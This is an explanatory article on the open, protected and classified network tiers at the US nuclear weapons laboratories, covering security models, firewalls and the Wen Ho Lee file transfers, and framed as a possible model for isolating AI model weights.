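# Open, protected and classified computer networks at the US nuclear weapons laboratories, and their use as a model for isolating AI model weights

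## What the three laboratories protect and why they separate their networks

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California and Sandia National Laboratories, which has sites in both states, design and maintain the nuclear weapons of the United States. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia engineers most of the other parts of a weapon. Contractors run all three for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy. Each laboratory divides its computers among three network tiers. The open tier serves approved outside collaborators, the protected tier holds sensitive but unclassified material, and the classified tier holds nuclear weapons data and is separate from the other two. The arrangement also interests people who worry about the theft of advanced AI systems, because a trained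 model's weights are stored in files, and anyone who copies those files can run the model.

### Weapons work and open science

The United States has not tested a nuclear explosive since 1992, so the laboratories judge the condition of aging warheads largely by simulation and by experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. They call this work stockpile stewardship, and the NNSA pays for much of the computing through its Advanced Simulation and Computing program. The laboratories keep buying new computers. By June 2026 Livermore had put a new cluster, Lynx, into production for stewardship and other national security work, according to Nextgov's *Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore* (2026).

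The same laboratories also do much science unrelated to warheads, sometimes on the same machines. The briefing *High-Performance Computing at Los Alamos* (Mohd-Yusof, 2011) describes unclassified projects on Roadrunner, the first computer to perform a thousand trillion calculations a second (a petaflop). These projects included work on the family tree of HIV and on laser plasmas in fusion research. By the time of the briefing, Los Alamos listed Roadrunner as a classified system. A separate, entirely unclassified Los Alamos fund offers computer time through peer review to every scientist and engineer at the laboratory, and outside collaborators can share that time.

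The laboratories also need open computers for recruitment. The Los Alamos workforce included 1,860 students and 400 postdoctoral researchers in fiscal year 2019, and about a third of all employees had once been one or the other (Martinez, Connor and colleagues, *HPC Infrastructure Security*, 2020). A young physicist can start on an open problem with a university group and later, with a clearance, apply the same skills to warhead simulations. Without open computers, a laboratory would lose the university group and probably the physicist, but it has to keep warhead data on separate machines that strangers can't reach from the internet.

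Most staff work between those extremes, on the protected tier. *Network Operations at Sandia National Laboratories* (Rarick, 2007) listed more than 26,000 machines on Sandia's protected tier, about 2,900 on the open tier, 3,800 on the classified network and 1,100 classified machines connected to no network. Supercomputing capacity is divided differently, and the split varies by laboratory. At Los Alamos in 2011, the classified machines had about eight times the capacity of the unclassified ones. At Sandia in October 2020, by the laboratory's own tally, the protected tier had 8.4 petaflops, the classified tier 5.2 and the open tier less than 0.5.

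### The kinds of information

A file's contents determine which tier may hold it. Public information is the least restricted, but according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Getting Started with Classified*, Sandia employees must still submit information for formal review before releasing it to an uncontrolled audience. This requirement covers releases to Congress.

Export-controlled information is technical data or software that US law forbids anyone to share with foreigners without a license or an exemption. A simulation code can be export-controlled even if nothing in it is secret. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) covers any unclassified material that law or government policy requires agencies to protect, such as personnel records.

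The laboratories handle two nuclear kinds of CUI more strictly than the rest. Unclassified controlled nuclear information (UCNI) covers alarm systems, guard procedures and transport routes for nuclear material, among other things, and can include declassified details of weapon design. According to the Department of Energy, people can read UCNI without a clearance if they need it for official duties, and foreigners can qualify under a formal agreement with the government. Naval nuclear propulsion information (NNPI) concerns the reactors that drive warships and submarines. NAVSUP, the Navy's supply command, defines it to include design, testing, operation and repair, and notes that it can be classified or unclassified. The unclassified part has its own entry in the official register, National Archives' *CUI Category*.

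Classified information carries two labels, a level and a category. The level depends on how much harm disclosure could do. Disclosure of Secret information could do serious damage to national security, according to the Department of Energy's *Chapter 3 Personnel Security* (2017). Confidential is the level below Secret, and Top Secret is the level above. The category depends on the subject. Restricted Data (RD) concerns the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. National Security Information is a separate category that includes intelligence, foreign government information and the weak points of installations. Secret Restricted Data is therefore nuclear information whose disclosure could do serious damage, and most of the classified computing at the three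 laboratories exists to handle it.

A derivative classifier decides which label fits. This is an employee trained in particular technologies and authorized in writing to make classification decisions about them. The specialization matters because a fact that is unclassified in connection with one technology may be classified in connection with another.

### Clearances and need-to-know

The Department of Energy grants two main clearances, L and Q. The investigation for an L is similar to the one other agencies use for a Secret clearance, and the one for a Q is similar to that for Top Secret. However, the department regards Restricted Data as more sensitive than National Security Information of the same level, so Secret Restricted Data requires a Q, as the department's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* states. An L holder may therefore read a Secret intelligence report but not a Secret weapon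 drawing.

Only adult US citizens can apply for either. The laboratories have an open tier in large part because a foreign postdoc cannot get onto the classified tier, however well the laboratory knows her.

A clearance makes a person eligible for access to classified information, but the holder must also have a need-to-know, meaning that their current work requires that particular information. Sandia National Laboratories' *The DOE Personnel Clearance Process* rules out access based on office, position or clearance alone. According to Sandia, employees need a Q clearance to request an account on its classified network, which handles information on a need-to-know basis.

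### The tiers and their names

Each laboratory named its networks for itself, and the names do not line up.

| Tier | Los Alamos | Livermore | Sandia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Turquoise network, or Open Collaborative Network | Collaboration Zone (CZ) | Sandia Open Network (SON); for supercomputing, External Collaboration Network (ECN) |
| Protected | Yellow network, or Unclassified Protected Network | Restricted Zone (RZ) | Sandia Restricted Network (SRN) |
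| Classified | Red network, or Secure Restricted Network in 2011 | Secure Computing Facility (SCF) | Sandia Classified Network (SCN) |

"SRN" is the abbreviation most likely to confuse readers. At Sandia it stands for the Sandia Restricted Network, an unclassified network from which staff reach the internet. In his 2011 briefing, Mohd-Yusof used it for the Secure Restricted Network at Los Alamos, which is classified and has no physical connection to any other network. A reader who applies the Sandia meaning to Los Alamos will wrongly conclude that weapons data is kept on a network with internet access.

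The name of Livermore's "Open Computing Facility" can also mislead, because "open" there means only "unclassified". The hierarchy published by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory shows that the facility contains both the Collaboration Zone and the Restricted Zone, so a machine in it may belong to the protected tier. The meanings of the color names have also changed. By October 2025 the turquoise network at Los Alamos had a Collaborative Enclave and a Restricted Enclave, for which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes different login procedures, so "turquoise" alone no longer identifies which kind of machine a person means.

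The laboratories also draw the line between the open and protected tiers in different places. In 2011 Los Alamos barred export-controlled code and data from its open tier, whereas Livermore now allows them on its open tier, along with most CUI other than UCNI and NNPI. Even the open tier restricts access. Martinez and colleagues described the Los Alamos version as "Internet accessible but still locked down". Collaborators log in through a gateway with credentials issued by the laboratory. The protected tier adds a firewall and stronger identity checks.

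### No reading up, no writing down

The theory behind this separation comes from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted to know how one computer could safely serve people with different clearances. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began a mathematical treatment of the problem at MITRE, a nonprofit research company, and the two rules that came out of the project are named after them. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, stated the rules compactly. Here λ(s) is the security label of a running program s, λ(o) is the label of a file o, and ≥ means "at least as sensitive as".

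- **No reading up:** s may read o only if λ(s) ≥ λ(o).
- **No writing down:** s may write to o only if λ(o) ≥ λ(s).

The reason for the writing rule is less obvious than the reason for the reading rule. Suppose a physicist has a file of warhead simulation results, marked Secret Restricted Data, and the draft of an unclassified conference paper. She opens both in one editing program. To read the results, the program must be running at the Secret level. If it may also save to the draft, it might copy some of the results there. The draft would still be labeled "unclassified", and every later decision that relied on that label would be wrong. Bell (1974), in *Secure Computer Systems*, argued that because such copying is possible, the system must refuse this combination of accesses even if no copying takes place.

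Sandhu worried that even an honest physicist's text editor might be a Trojan horse, a program that does its advertised job while secretly doing something else. The writing rule therefore restricts programs but not people. The physicist can still log in at the unclassified level and write her paper there, and the system relies on her to leave the secrets out.

Together, the two rules imply that if a program s reads file a and writes file b, then λ(b) ≥ λ(s) ≥ λ(a). Information therefore stays at the same level or moves to a higher one, even when it passes through a chain of programs. The scheme can also represent need-to-know if each label consists of a level and a set of projects. One label is then at least as sensitive as another only if its level is at least as high and its set includes all the other's projects. For example, a program labeled Secret for project A cannot read a Secret file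 from project B.

If the writing rule had no exceptions, nothing learned on the classified tier could ever leave it, including results that are safe to publish. Bell allowed "trusted" programs to break the rule if someone first showed that they would not mix information of different levels. Moving a file down from the classified tier is a similar exception, but it relies on a person's judgment instead of that demonstration. Sandia allows such transfers only through an authorized transfer point.

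The rules also do not prevent a Secret program from signaling to an unclassified program on the same computer. The Secret program can repeatedly fill and release the computer's memory in a coded pattern, which the unclassified program reads by noticing when memory runs short. Sandhu called such signaling a covert channel and put the possible rate as high as several million bits per second where nobody has tried to suppress it. This is a strong argument for separate machines over one partitioned machine, because two programs that share no memory or processor cannot signal in this way.

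Separate machines cost more. Sandia's Red Storm supercomputer connected to both an unclassified and a classified network, and *Red Storm Infrastructure* reports that nearly every service on the unclassified network had to be duplicated on the classified one.

### Upward and downward transfer

Bell and LaPadula's rules protect only secrecy. They allow an unclassified program to write to a Secret file, and therefore to damage or falsify it. Kenneth Biba, another MITRE researcher, proposed reversing the rules to protect integrity, which means that data and software are what their owners think they are. Under Biba's rules, trustworthy programs may not read from less trustworthy sources, and less trustworthy programs may not write to trustworthy files.

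The two directions of transfer carry different dangers. A file moving down from the classified tier may contain secrets that the reviewer missed. Upward transfer discloses nothing by itself, because people on the classified tier may read unclassified files anyway, but it can bring in a corrupted data set or a Trojan horse. In *Protecting knowledge* (Gibson and Lunn, 2026), Rich Taylor, who leads a network security group at Los Alamos, warned that "even subtle manipulations" of engineering software could compromise the design of a weapon. The dangers can also combine if a Trojan horse that came up in a software update hides secrets in a file that is due to go down.

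Sandhu showed that applying Bell and LaPadula's rules and Biba's rules to a single set of labels forbids information flow in both directions, because each program can then read and write only at its own level. The closest hardware equivalent is an air gap, the absence of any network connection between two systems, so that data crosses only on physical media such as tapes or disks. Even with an air gap around the classified tier, the laboratories' classified networks connect to one another, and a user at Livermore can log in to a classified machine at Los Alamos.

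The classified tier needs new software and data from outside, so an air gap that no media could cross would be unworkable. A one-way link, or data diode, is hardware that can carry data in only one direction, here from an unclassified system to a classified one. It physically enforces the ban on "writing down", which means moving data from a higher classification level to a lower one. It does not protect integrity, because a Trojan horse can travel up the link as easily as legitimate software or data. A laboratory that installs a diode no longer has an air gap in the upward direction and must inspect what it sends.

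### How a boundary fails

An outside intruder enters the network without authorization through some connection, perhaps with a stolen password. Firewalls and strong login checks are meant to prevent this. The open tier is the most exposed because collaborators must be able to reach it from elsewhere. An air gap blocks the intruder's direct route to the classified tier, but the intruder can still tamper with something that an employee will later carry across.

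An insider already has a clearance and an account. Bell and LaPadula's rules do little to stop an insider because they govern the movement of information between levels. A thief with the same clearance as a file's owner can read the file without breaking any rule. An air gap does not help much either if the insider can copy files to a disk and walk out with it. Need-to-know limits how much one person can take. Beyond that, the laboratory depends on background checks, records of who copied what, and control over the devices that can write to removable media.

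A spill occurs when classified information appears on a system not approved for it, usually by mistake. It can happen without any transfer between tiers, as when a scientist types a classified number from memory into an unclassified email. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) groups deliberate and careless disclosure of UCNI together as "intentional or negligent transfer", but the two need very different remedies. Searching for malicious behavior will not find an accidental spill. Sandia tells staff who are unsure about a document on a classified system to mark it at the highest level the system can hold until a derivative classifier has reviewed it. This rule helps only when staff have doubts, and presumably many people who cause spills have none. A spill can then lead to further damage, because the misplaced information sits on a network that an outside intruder has some chance of reaching.

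## 1970s to 1999: from one partitioned computer system to firewalls

From the 1970s, Los Alamos ran classified and unclassified computing on one system, the Integrated Computing Network, which joined supercomputers, terminals, printers and a common file store. *Computer Interfacing at L.A.S.L*, a laboratory report, traces the network to rapid growth in remote computing and shared file storage. Each supercomputer belonged to one security partition, but they all shared the file store, and only software kept unclassified users from accessing Secret files.

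### One file store for every level

*Common File System Specifications* (Blood, Christman and colleagues, 1977) set out the plan for the store, which went into service in June 1979. By 1983 the network had 40 computers, including five Cray-1 supercomputers, and about 4,500 people used it from more than 2,500 terminals (Collins, Devaney and Willbanks, 1983, *A Network File-Storage System*). The store then held a million files totalling 12 trillion bits, or about 1.5 terabytes, up from 480,000 files less than two years earlier (Collins, Devaney and Willbanks, 1982, *A Network File Storage System*). The main computers had no permanent storage of their own and deleted any user file nobody had opened for 17 hours, so almost everything worth keeping ended up in the shared store.

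The network had a secure partition for classified work, a closed partition for administration, and an open partition for any user with a valid account. Most equipment, including the supercomputers and terminals, physically sat in one of the three. The file store did not, and it allowed what Collins and colleagues called "controlled file sharing" between partitions. One switch connected the parts of the network, and a common system produced printouts, graphics and microfilm.

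Sharing one store let scientists fetch a file from any computer that was allowed to have it, and the laboratory did not need to buy three stores or maintain several copies of everything. Operators also had to mount only a tenth as many magnetic tapes as in 1976, which probably improved security because there were fewer tapes to lose.

### How the store decided on a request

Suppose a weapon designer wants a Secret file of simulation results. Under the 1977 specification and the later division into partitions, her request went through these steps:

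1. She logs in at a terminal in the secure partition. A component called the Network Security Controller checks her password against her user number.
2. Her computer sends the store a request containing her user number, the level of the request, the location of the file and the file's own password.
3. The store compares the two levels. If r is the request and f is the file, the store continues only if λ(r) ≥ λ(f), which is the rule against reading up.
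4. The store follows the path from the top directory to the file and collects her privileges on the way. An entry along the path can add to the privileges she has so far, limit them or replace them. At the end she must have permission to read the file.
5. The store checks the file's password, which is compulsory for classified files.
6. If every check succeeds, the store copies the file to her computer's disk. It logs all transactions involving classified files, including the illegal ones.

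A request from the open partition would presumably carry an unclassified level and fail at step 3, even with the right password. A request from a cleared colleague on another project would pass step 3 but fail at step 4, which enforced need-to-know.

To save a new file n in directory d, the specification requires λ(r) ≥ λ(d) ≥ λ(n), so the file's label can be no higher than the level of the request. Bell and LaPadula's writing rule requires the opposite, λ(n) ≥ λ(r). At Los Alamos, a program working at the Secret level could therefore save a file marked "unclassified".

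The Los Alamos rule did provide the kind of integrity protection that Biba wanted. Replacing or deleting a file also required a request at least as high as the file's label, so an unclassified program could not damage a Secret file.

Blood and colleagues also guarded against some kinds of mislabeling. The store did not allow a copy to have a lower label than its original. If someone replaced the contents of a Secret file with data declared unclassified, the store raised the data's label to Secret. But both protections worked only inside the store, and once the designer had fetched her file, it was an ordinary file on a supercomputer's disk. She could save it to the store again under a new name and a lower label, and the store could not detect this because it treated every file as a string of bytes.

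The official way to change a file's classification was to delete the file and save it again with a new label. The software did not require a derivative classifier's approval, so any such review had to happen outside the software. Each supercomputer's operating system could have added its own check, but the store's rules for saving did not require one.

### What the labels took for granted

The store relied on users to label their files honestly and correctly. This had some justification, because the people in the secure partition had clearances, and a cleared person who wanted to betray secrets could also memorize them or carry out a printout. But the store handled about 13,000 file accesses a day, too many for anyone to review every entry in the log. The risk was real, since the Los Alamos scientist Wen Ho Lee began moving classified files to the open partition in 1993.

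Honest users could not guarantee security either, because a Trojan horse in the designer's editing program could have saved a Secret file with a lower classification label without her knowledge.

The Bettis Atomic Power Laboratory, which worked on naval reactors, found a similar weakness when it adapted the Unix operating system for its supercomputer. DeVries (1990) explained in *A Secure File Manager for UNIX* that one person could have two logins at different classification levels. A standard command let the user switch between the logins and pass data between them, which gave the data the wrong classification. Bettis disabled the command for everyone except administrators. This blocked one route without relying on users to follow rules, but the laboratory had to know about the route first.

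The arrangement also depended on the software running the store having no serious errors. Two IBM computers, one a backup, controlled the store, and the file programs ran as ordinary applications on IBM's unmodified operating system. A bug in the file programs or the operating system could in principle have delivered a Secret file to the open partition. Putting the supercomputers in separate partitions would not have prevented this, because all of them could reach the same store.

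Los Alamos kept this risk fairly small. Unlike its older file system, Hydra, the new one had no direct connections to the computers it served. Other machines on the network could not access the disks and tapes directly. They could only request one of 13 defined functions, such as fetching or deleting a file, from the control computers. Programmers could examine those functions much more thoroughly than a whole supercomputer operating system.

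The assumption about users seems the weaker of the two, because a user with ordinary permissions could mislabel a file with a documented command, whereas an attacker had to find a bug in the store before exploiting it.

### Livermore's separate facilities

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory built its main network, Octopus, for classified work. The laboratory dates it to 1964 and describes it as a local classified time-sharing network, in which many people used the same computers at once. In *Planning a Computer Network*, Fletcher (1975) reported that it served more than 1,000 users, including clerks, librarians and scientists. Octopus connected nearly all of the laboratory's computers to a shared trillion-bit data store.

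Octopus controlled access to files differently from the Los Alamos store. Each user had a root directory and could open any file that a chain of pointers from that directory led to. An owner shared a file by giving a colleague a pointer to it. This enforced need-to-know, but Fletcher did not mention any comparison of levels. Presumably everyone on Octopus had a suitable clearance, so such a comparison would have mattered little.

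The network's designers were confident in their software. *The Octopus Computer Network* (Fletcher, 1973) explained that the operating system checked every request from a user's program. Fletcher thought that this and a few other "rather obvious principles" solved the problem of software security. His *Principles of Design in the Octopus Computer Network* called the software "entirely secure" except for programmers' oversights and careless implementation. That is a very large exception, since most security holes in software are oversights. Fletcher also thought that a formal proof of the system's correctness would take too long and that people would have reason to doubt the proof.

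Fletcher was more cautious about people. Octopus generated each password from six random letters, kept it secret even from administrators, and used a dedicated pair of computers to check it. But the laboratory had "no choice but to trust" the group of about 20 programmers who designed and maintained the system. He also warned that it was extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to secure an insecure system by adding to it later.

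In 1974 Livermore opened a separate computer center for unclassified fusion research, with a Control Data 6600 "borrowed" from the weapons program, according to *NERSC@40* (NERSC, 2014). NERSC, the center's successor, says nobody had previously used so powerful a machine for unclassified science. Livermore later described its main computing center as one open facility and one secure facility.

Separate storage makes mislabeling less dangerous. In a shared store, lowering a file's label can be enough to make it available to unclassified users. If the two facilities have separate stores, somebody must also move the file between them, which gives the laboratory a chance to stop the transfer. Separate stores require duplicate equipment, which was a serious objection when a trillion-bit store was among the largest in the world.

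### Connecting to the internet

The risks on the unclassified side grew as the laboratories joined outside networks. By August 1989 the Los Alamos network was connected to ten of them, including the military's MILNET and the academic NSFNET, according to NNSC's directory entry *Los Alamos National Laboratory Integrated Computing Network* (1989). Remote users could do classified work up to the Secret level over encrypted links, and the network accepted telephone connections for both classified and unclassified computing. The entry still described a single "multi-security level" system with common file and print servers.

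Passwords were often the main barrier to intruders on the laboratories' unclassified computers, and the laboratories did not always notice break-ins. The Los Angeles Times' *The Case of the Internet Mole* describes how Livermore learned from a reporter in 1994 that one of its internet-connected computers held a large collection of pornography. Officials insisted that the computer held only unclassified information. The incident probably did not harm national security, but anyone who can store pictures on a laboratory's computer may also be able to copy its files.

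### Sandia's internal and external networks

By 1996 Sandia had divided its unclassified network in two. *Some Early Experiences with DCE/DFS and HPSS at Sandia National Laboratories/NM* (Jennings, Machin and colleagues, 1996) calls the parts the external open environment and the internal restricted environment. All sensitive and proprietary data belonged in the internal part, along with most employees' workstations. A screening router between the two parts examined each message's addressing information and blocked any message that did not match the permitted kinds. Sandia's classified network remained completely separate. The two unclassified parts correspond closely to Sandia's later open and protected tiers.

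But weapons simulation needed computers that people could reach from both sides of the boundary, so Sandia ran one login and file-sharing system, the Distributed Computing Environment (DCE), across it. Messages between computers carry a port number that identifies the program they are for. Sandia configured DCE to use only a limited range of ports so that its traffic could pass through the router. To hide an internal file server from the outside, administrators left this port restriction off.

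This default was sensible because an administrator who forgot the setting would make a server unreachable from outside, which people would soon complain about, rather than expose its files. But badly configured machines responded slowly or not at all, and two companies' versions of DCE for Windows NT ignored the port restriction. Sandia found temporary changes to the firewall that seemed to let one combination of Windows software work. Such exceptions can weaken a firewall over time if nobody removes them.

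Sandia wanted each person to have one password for the whole unclassified network, so someone who stole a password from a machine outside the router might have been able to use it on machines inside. The three laboratories had also agreed to recognize one another's DCE logins, although each could still refuse access to particular resources. Classified computing had a separate password, and Sandia reached other sites' classified machines through SecureNet, an encrypted network.

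### The Los Alamos firewall

Los Alamos was slower to act. "Before 1998 there was no firewall," three of its staff recalled in *Evolving Mission Demands Agile Network Security* (Clifford, Land and Raichur, 2011). The laboratory began planning in 1997 to divide its unclassified network, and its director ordered better computer security in December 1998. It finished the firewall in March 1999, according to Route Fifty's *DOE builds firewall at lab to fend off hackers*.

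The firewall closed off about 99 percent of Los Alamos's unclassified network to the public, including desktop computers, printers and supercomputers. Of its roughly 17,000 networked devices, the laboratory left only about 150 web servers outside the firewall and moved its public information to them. The move broke many web links, some of which were still broken three weeks later. The laboratory built the firewall itself because no commercial product had all the features it needed for its many subnetworks.

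The firewall consisted of routers, proxy servers (which pass on requests so that outsiders don't connect directly to internal machines) and other devices spread across the laboratory. The public and protected parts still used the same backbone, the main cabling and equipment that carry traffic around the site. Routers and switches determined which part each device belonged to, and one router could serve both. Los Alamos was again relying on correct software settings to separate users of shared equipment, though here a mistake would expose unclassified material.

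Phil Wood, one of the network engineers, told Route Fifty that the firewall had one purpose, "to reduce hacker activity", and that he saw several hackers trying to get in each week. The firewall was well suited to that purpose, but it could do little about an employee who already had an account inside, which was the problem in the Lee case, then in the news.

The builders recalled that persuading colleagues was harder than the technical work. Many users wanted their machines to stay outside the firewall, where outsiders could reach them easily, and a policy board had to decide which ones could stay there. Clifford and colleagues noted that the machines left outside had no network protection until Los Alamos installed a second firewall.

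## 1993 to 2000: the Wen Ho Lee transfers and the response

Wen Ho Lee, a specialist in fluid dynamics at Los Alamos, held a Q clearance and worked on weapon simulation codes in X Division, the group that designs thermonuclear weapons. In 1993 and 1994 he moved 19 archives of classified files from the secure partition of the laboratory's network to the open one and copied 17 of them to nine portable tapes. He made a tenth tape in 1997. Investigators recovered three of the tapes. The other seven were still missing in December 2001, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001). Lee pleaded guilty to one felony and was not convicted of espionage.

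### What Lee copied

The December 1999 *Indictment* in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico describes each archive. The archives were TAR files, which pack many files into one. According to the grand jury, fifteen held Secret Restricted Data and four held Confidential Restricted Data. Their contents included source code, the human-readable instructions for programs that simulate a nuclear explosion, and input files with the dimensions and materials of particular weapons. One archive held a version of a design code that could run unaltered on a Sun workstation, though it included less of the physics than the supercomputer version.

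The Senate Judiciary Committee put the total transferred at more than 806 megabytes, or over 400,000 pages. That is slightly more than one compact disc could hold. The file store had held about 1.5 terabytes ten years earlier, so the volume alone would not have stood out in the store as a whole.

### From the secure partition to tape

Janet Reno, the attorney general, and Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, later described Lee's method to the Senate. According to Reno and Freeh's *Statement for the Record* (2000) and the indictment, he usually worked as follows in 1993 and 1994:

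1. He collected classified files in a directory on the secure partition. Need-to-know should have limited what he could collect, but he had no direct work on much of the material.
2. He saved the archive with the typed instruction "CL=U", which told the file store that the contents were unclassified. The store accepted his word for it.
3. He used a computer called Machine C to reassign the archive from the secure partition to the open one. Only people with Q clearances could do this, and each user was responsible for checking that the file really was unclassified.
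4. He saved the archive in his own directory on the open partition and usually deleted the relabeled copy on the secure side.
5. He copied the archive to tape on a colleague's computer in another division.

Machine C had a legitimate use. Scientists often ran unclassified problems on the secure partition, which had more powerful computers, and needed to get the results back to the open partition. The machine blocked files that still carried a classified label, and Reno and Freeh reported that Lee spent hours trying unsuccessfully to move such files. This check would have stopped an honest mistake, but Lee could change the label himself. Because both partitions shared one store, changing the label was enough to let the open partition read the archive.

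The rule on tapes was better because it required a second person, but it applied only inside X Division. Individual scientists there had no tape drives at the time and could copy files to tape only with the help of a division computer specialist. Lee's colleague in the other division showed him how to log in and use the tape drive there, and Lee obtained the colleague's access number. The colleague's computer could not reach the secure partition, but by then the archives were on the open one. The downloading took nearly 40 hours over 70 days, and prosecutors said Lee moved the files on nights and weekends, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prosecutors Raise Stakes in Nuclear Secrets Case*.

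The archives stayed on the open partition until early 1999, and anyone with Lee's user number and password could have opened them over the internet. Lee did so from Taiwan in March 1998 and took two unclassified files from one archive. According to the Department of Justice's *Final Report* (2000), the FBI could not tell from the logs whether he, or somebody using his password, had taken classified files in the same way. The missing tapes may therefore not be the only copies that left the laboratory.

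### The tape made after the networks were separate

In 1995 Los Alamos replaced the shared file store with two stores on separate networks. In Route Fifty's *Energy labs tighten up* (2000), a former employee named Mechels said the classified and unclassified networks were not physically separated until 1995, while a laboratory spokesman said they always had been. The indictment supports Mechels, at least for the file store.

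Putting the two sides on separate networks closed the route that Lee had used. By 1997, however, the laboratory allowed users to attach tape drives directly to the secure system, and Lee copied six more classified files straight to a tape. They included the latest version of a code for designing the first stage of a weapon. This tape held the most current material and was the easiest to make, because he no longer needed a false label, Machine C or a colleague's computer.

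### NADIR and the missed warnings

Los Alamos had software, the Network Anomaly Detection and Intrusion Reporter (NADIR), that was meant to notice this kind of behavior. According to a laboratory paper, *NADIR*, the software summarized each user's activity in a weekly profile, compared it with rules about normal and suspicious behavior, and reported suspicious cases to human auditors. It watched sensible things, which a second paper, *NADIR (Network Anomaly Detection and Intrusion Reporter)*, lists as logins, the movement and storage of files, and job scheduling.

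NADIR flagged Lee's massive downloading in August 1993, but nobody asked him for an explanation. The Senate Judiciary Committee recounted testimony about the 1993 alert from Cheryl Wampler, of the laboratory's computer office.

The Department of Energy told the committee that an average of 180 users a week exceeded NADIR's thresholds, or more than 9,000 alerts a year. The laboratory had one investigator to review them. Many other scientists were moving files at the time because the laboratory was preparing to split the store, so a large transfer from the secure partition to the open one looked like preparation for the split, which would soon make such transfers impossible.

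The committee thought that somebody could at least have compared the flagged names with a list of people already under investigation. This would not have caught Lee in August 1993, because the FBI did not open its inquiry into him until April 1994. It might have worked in 1994, since he kept moving files for more than a month after the inquiry began. The committee assumed that NADIR flagged him again that year, but the records are missing.

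Another weakness was that NADIR raised an alert about a transfer from the secure partition to the open one only if the transfer was unusual in some way, such as its size or the hour. A thief who moved a few files at a time during the working day might never have appeared on the list, however many investigators were reviewing it.

The FBI had better opportunities than the laboratory's auditors to discover the transfers. Randy Bellows, a federal prosecutor, led the review that produced the *Final Report*, often called the Bellows report. His team concluded that the FBI should have searched Lee's computer systems in 1996 and in 1997 or 1998. It thought the FBI should also have searched them in 1994, though it considered this a closer question. The file store's logs already recorded the transfers in 1994, and a weapons scientist would have recognized the files as classified from their names alone.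 The team thought that a timely search might have caught Lee making the 1997 tape.

The obstacle was a legal misunderstanding. In November 1996 an FBI lawyer advised that agents needed a court order unless the laboratory's computers displayed a banner warning users about monitoring. The agents believed there was no banner, but both the secure and the open networks had them, and Lee had signed a form in April 1995 consenting to monitoring. An agent in Albuquerque also received a copy of a laboratory policy that allowed officials to audit any user's computer without notice. He had agreed to forward it to headquarters but never did.

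Lee remained in X Division for more than two and a half years after the FBI opened a full espionage investigation in May 1996. He kept his access throughout, and the FBI insisted that nobody restrict it during the investigation. The Department of Justice blamed both the FBI and the Energy Department for not seeing how much damage he could do from his own workstation without entering the vault.

Los Alamos finally removed Lee's access on December 23, 1998. On January 4, 1999, he asked the computer help desk to restore his account on the secure system, and the staff, who did not know why he had lost it, reactivated it. He then deleted files from the X Division server. Between January 20 and February 10 he also deleted more than 360 files from his directories on the open network, and the help desk told him how to delete the automatic backup copies. The laboratory later recovered the files from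 its archive.

A search of Lee's offices, not automatic monitoring, led to the discovery of the transfers. Lee agreed to the search on March 5, 1999, and agents found a one-page printout of file names in a notebook. An X Division physicist saw that the names appeared to refer to weapons files and that the directory was on the open network.

### One guilty plea

The FBI had been investigating China's suspected acquisition of design information about the W-88, an American warhead, rather than the transfers. The FBI never showed that Lee was responsible for that loss. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the government had begun a new investigation of the loss by September 1999, and Lee was apparently no longer a suspect.

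Los Alamos fired Lee on March 8, 1999, and the grand jury indicted him on December 10 on 59 counts concerning the files and tapes. Many counts alleged that he had intended to injure the United States and to secure an advantage to a foreign nation, but none alleged that he had given anything to a foreign government. Reno and Freeh conceded that the FBI had found no direct evidence that he had. Their case for his intent was circumstantial: he had worked secretly, collected far more than his job required, and deleted the files once he knew about the investigation.

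Lee spent 278 days in solitary confinement without a trial. The prosecution ran into difficulties when the lead FBI agent had to correct his earlier testimony about what Lee had told the colleague whose computer he used. Judge Parker also ruled for the defense in a dispute over classified evidence, and the government feared that it would have to reveal weapons secrets in open court. On September 13, 2000, Lee pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining national defense information, and Parker sentenced him to time served. The judge told Lee, "I believe you were terribly wronged by being held in custody pretrial", and said that the executive branch had led him astray.

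Reno and Freeh still stood by all 59 counts. They said they had accepted the plea because it required Lee to answer questions under oath about the missing tapes. Shortly before the plea hearing, Lee first disclosed that he had made copies, so 14 or more tapes might be missing.

The Senate Judiciary Committee found neither Lee nor the government credible. It concluded that Lee had repeatedly lied to investigators, and it rejected the allegation that the government had singled him out because of his ethnicity. It also called the investigation inept. Prosecutors had argued that Lee was too dangerous to be allowed to communicate freely, yet the government had not sought electronic surveillance of him after it learned about the tapes. The committee wondered whether the harsh conditions in jail were meant to extract a confession.

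People also disagreed about how sensitive the files were. Stephen Younger, who ran the nuclear weapons program at Los Alamos, testified that in the wrong hands they could "change the global strategic balance". Experts for the defense claimed that the material was already public. Reno and Freeh objected that these experts had not examined the tapes, but Parker gave the experts' testimony some weight. The Senate Judiciary Committee agreed with the government that the files were extremely sensitive.

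The indictment suggests that Younger was right about the kind of material and probably overstated the danger. The archives contained working design codes and the dimensions of real weapons. But the grand jury did not list any of them as Top Secret, and 42 of the 55 files in one archive were unclassified. Younger said the loss could change the strategic balance, which sounds worse than the "serious damage" that defines the Secret level.

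### The 1999 suspension

On April 2, 1999, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson ordered Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia to stop all classified computing. In the Los Angeles Times' *3 Labs Halt Use of Classified Computers* (1999), a department spokesman described the order as part of a general effort to improve security. Richardson let the laboratories resume the work after two weeks. On April 28, he confirmed that somebody had moved weapons codes to an unclassified system at Los Alamos.

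*Statement by Secretary of Energy Bill Richardson* (1999) listed the changes made in the meantime. The laboratories had installed hardware barriers between classified and unclassified machines in the same work area, including tamper-proof seals over hard drives. Two people now had to authorize any transfer of an unclassified file from a classified computer. The laboratories had also tightened need-to-know controls, and by the end of April they were to have software scanning unclassified files and outgoing email for classified content.

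The two-person rule dealt most directly with what Lee did in 1993 and 1994, which depended on his being able to declare a file unclassified and move it without anyone else's agreement. How much the rule helps depends on how closely the second person checks the file. A TAR file can contain thousands of files, and a busy colleague who approves one based on its label adds little protection.

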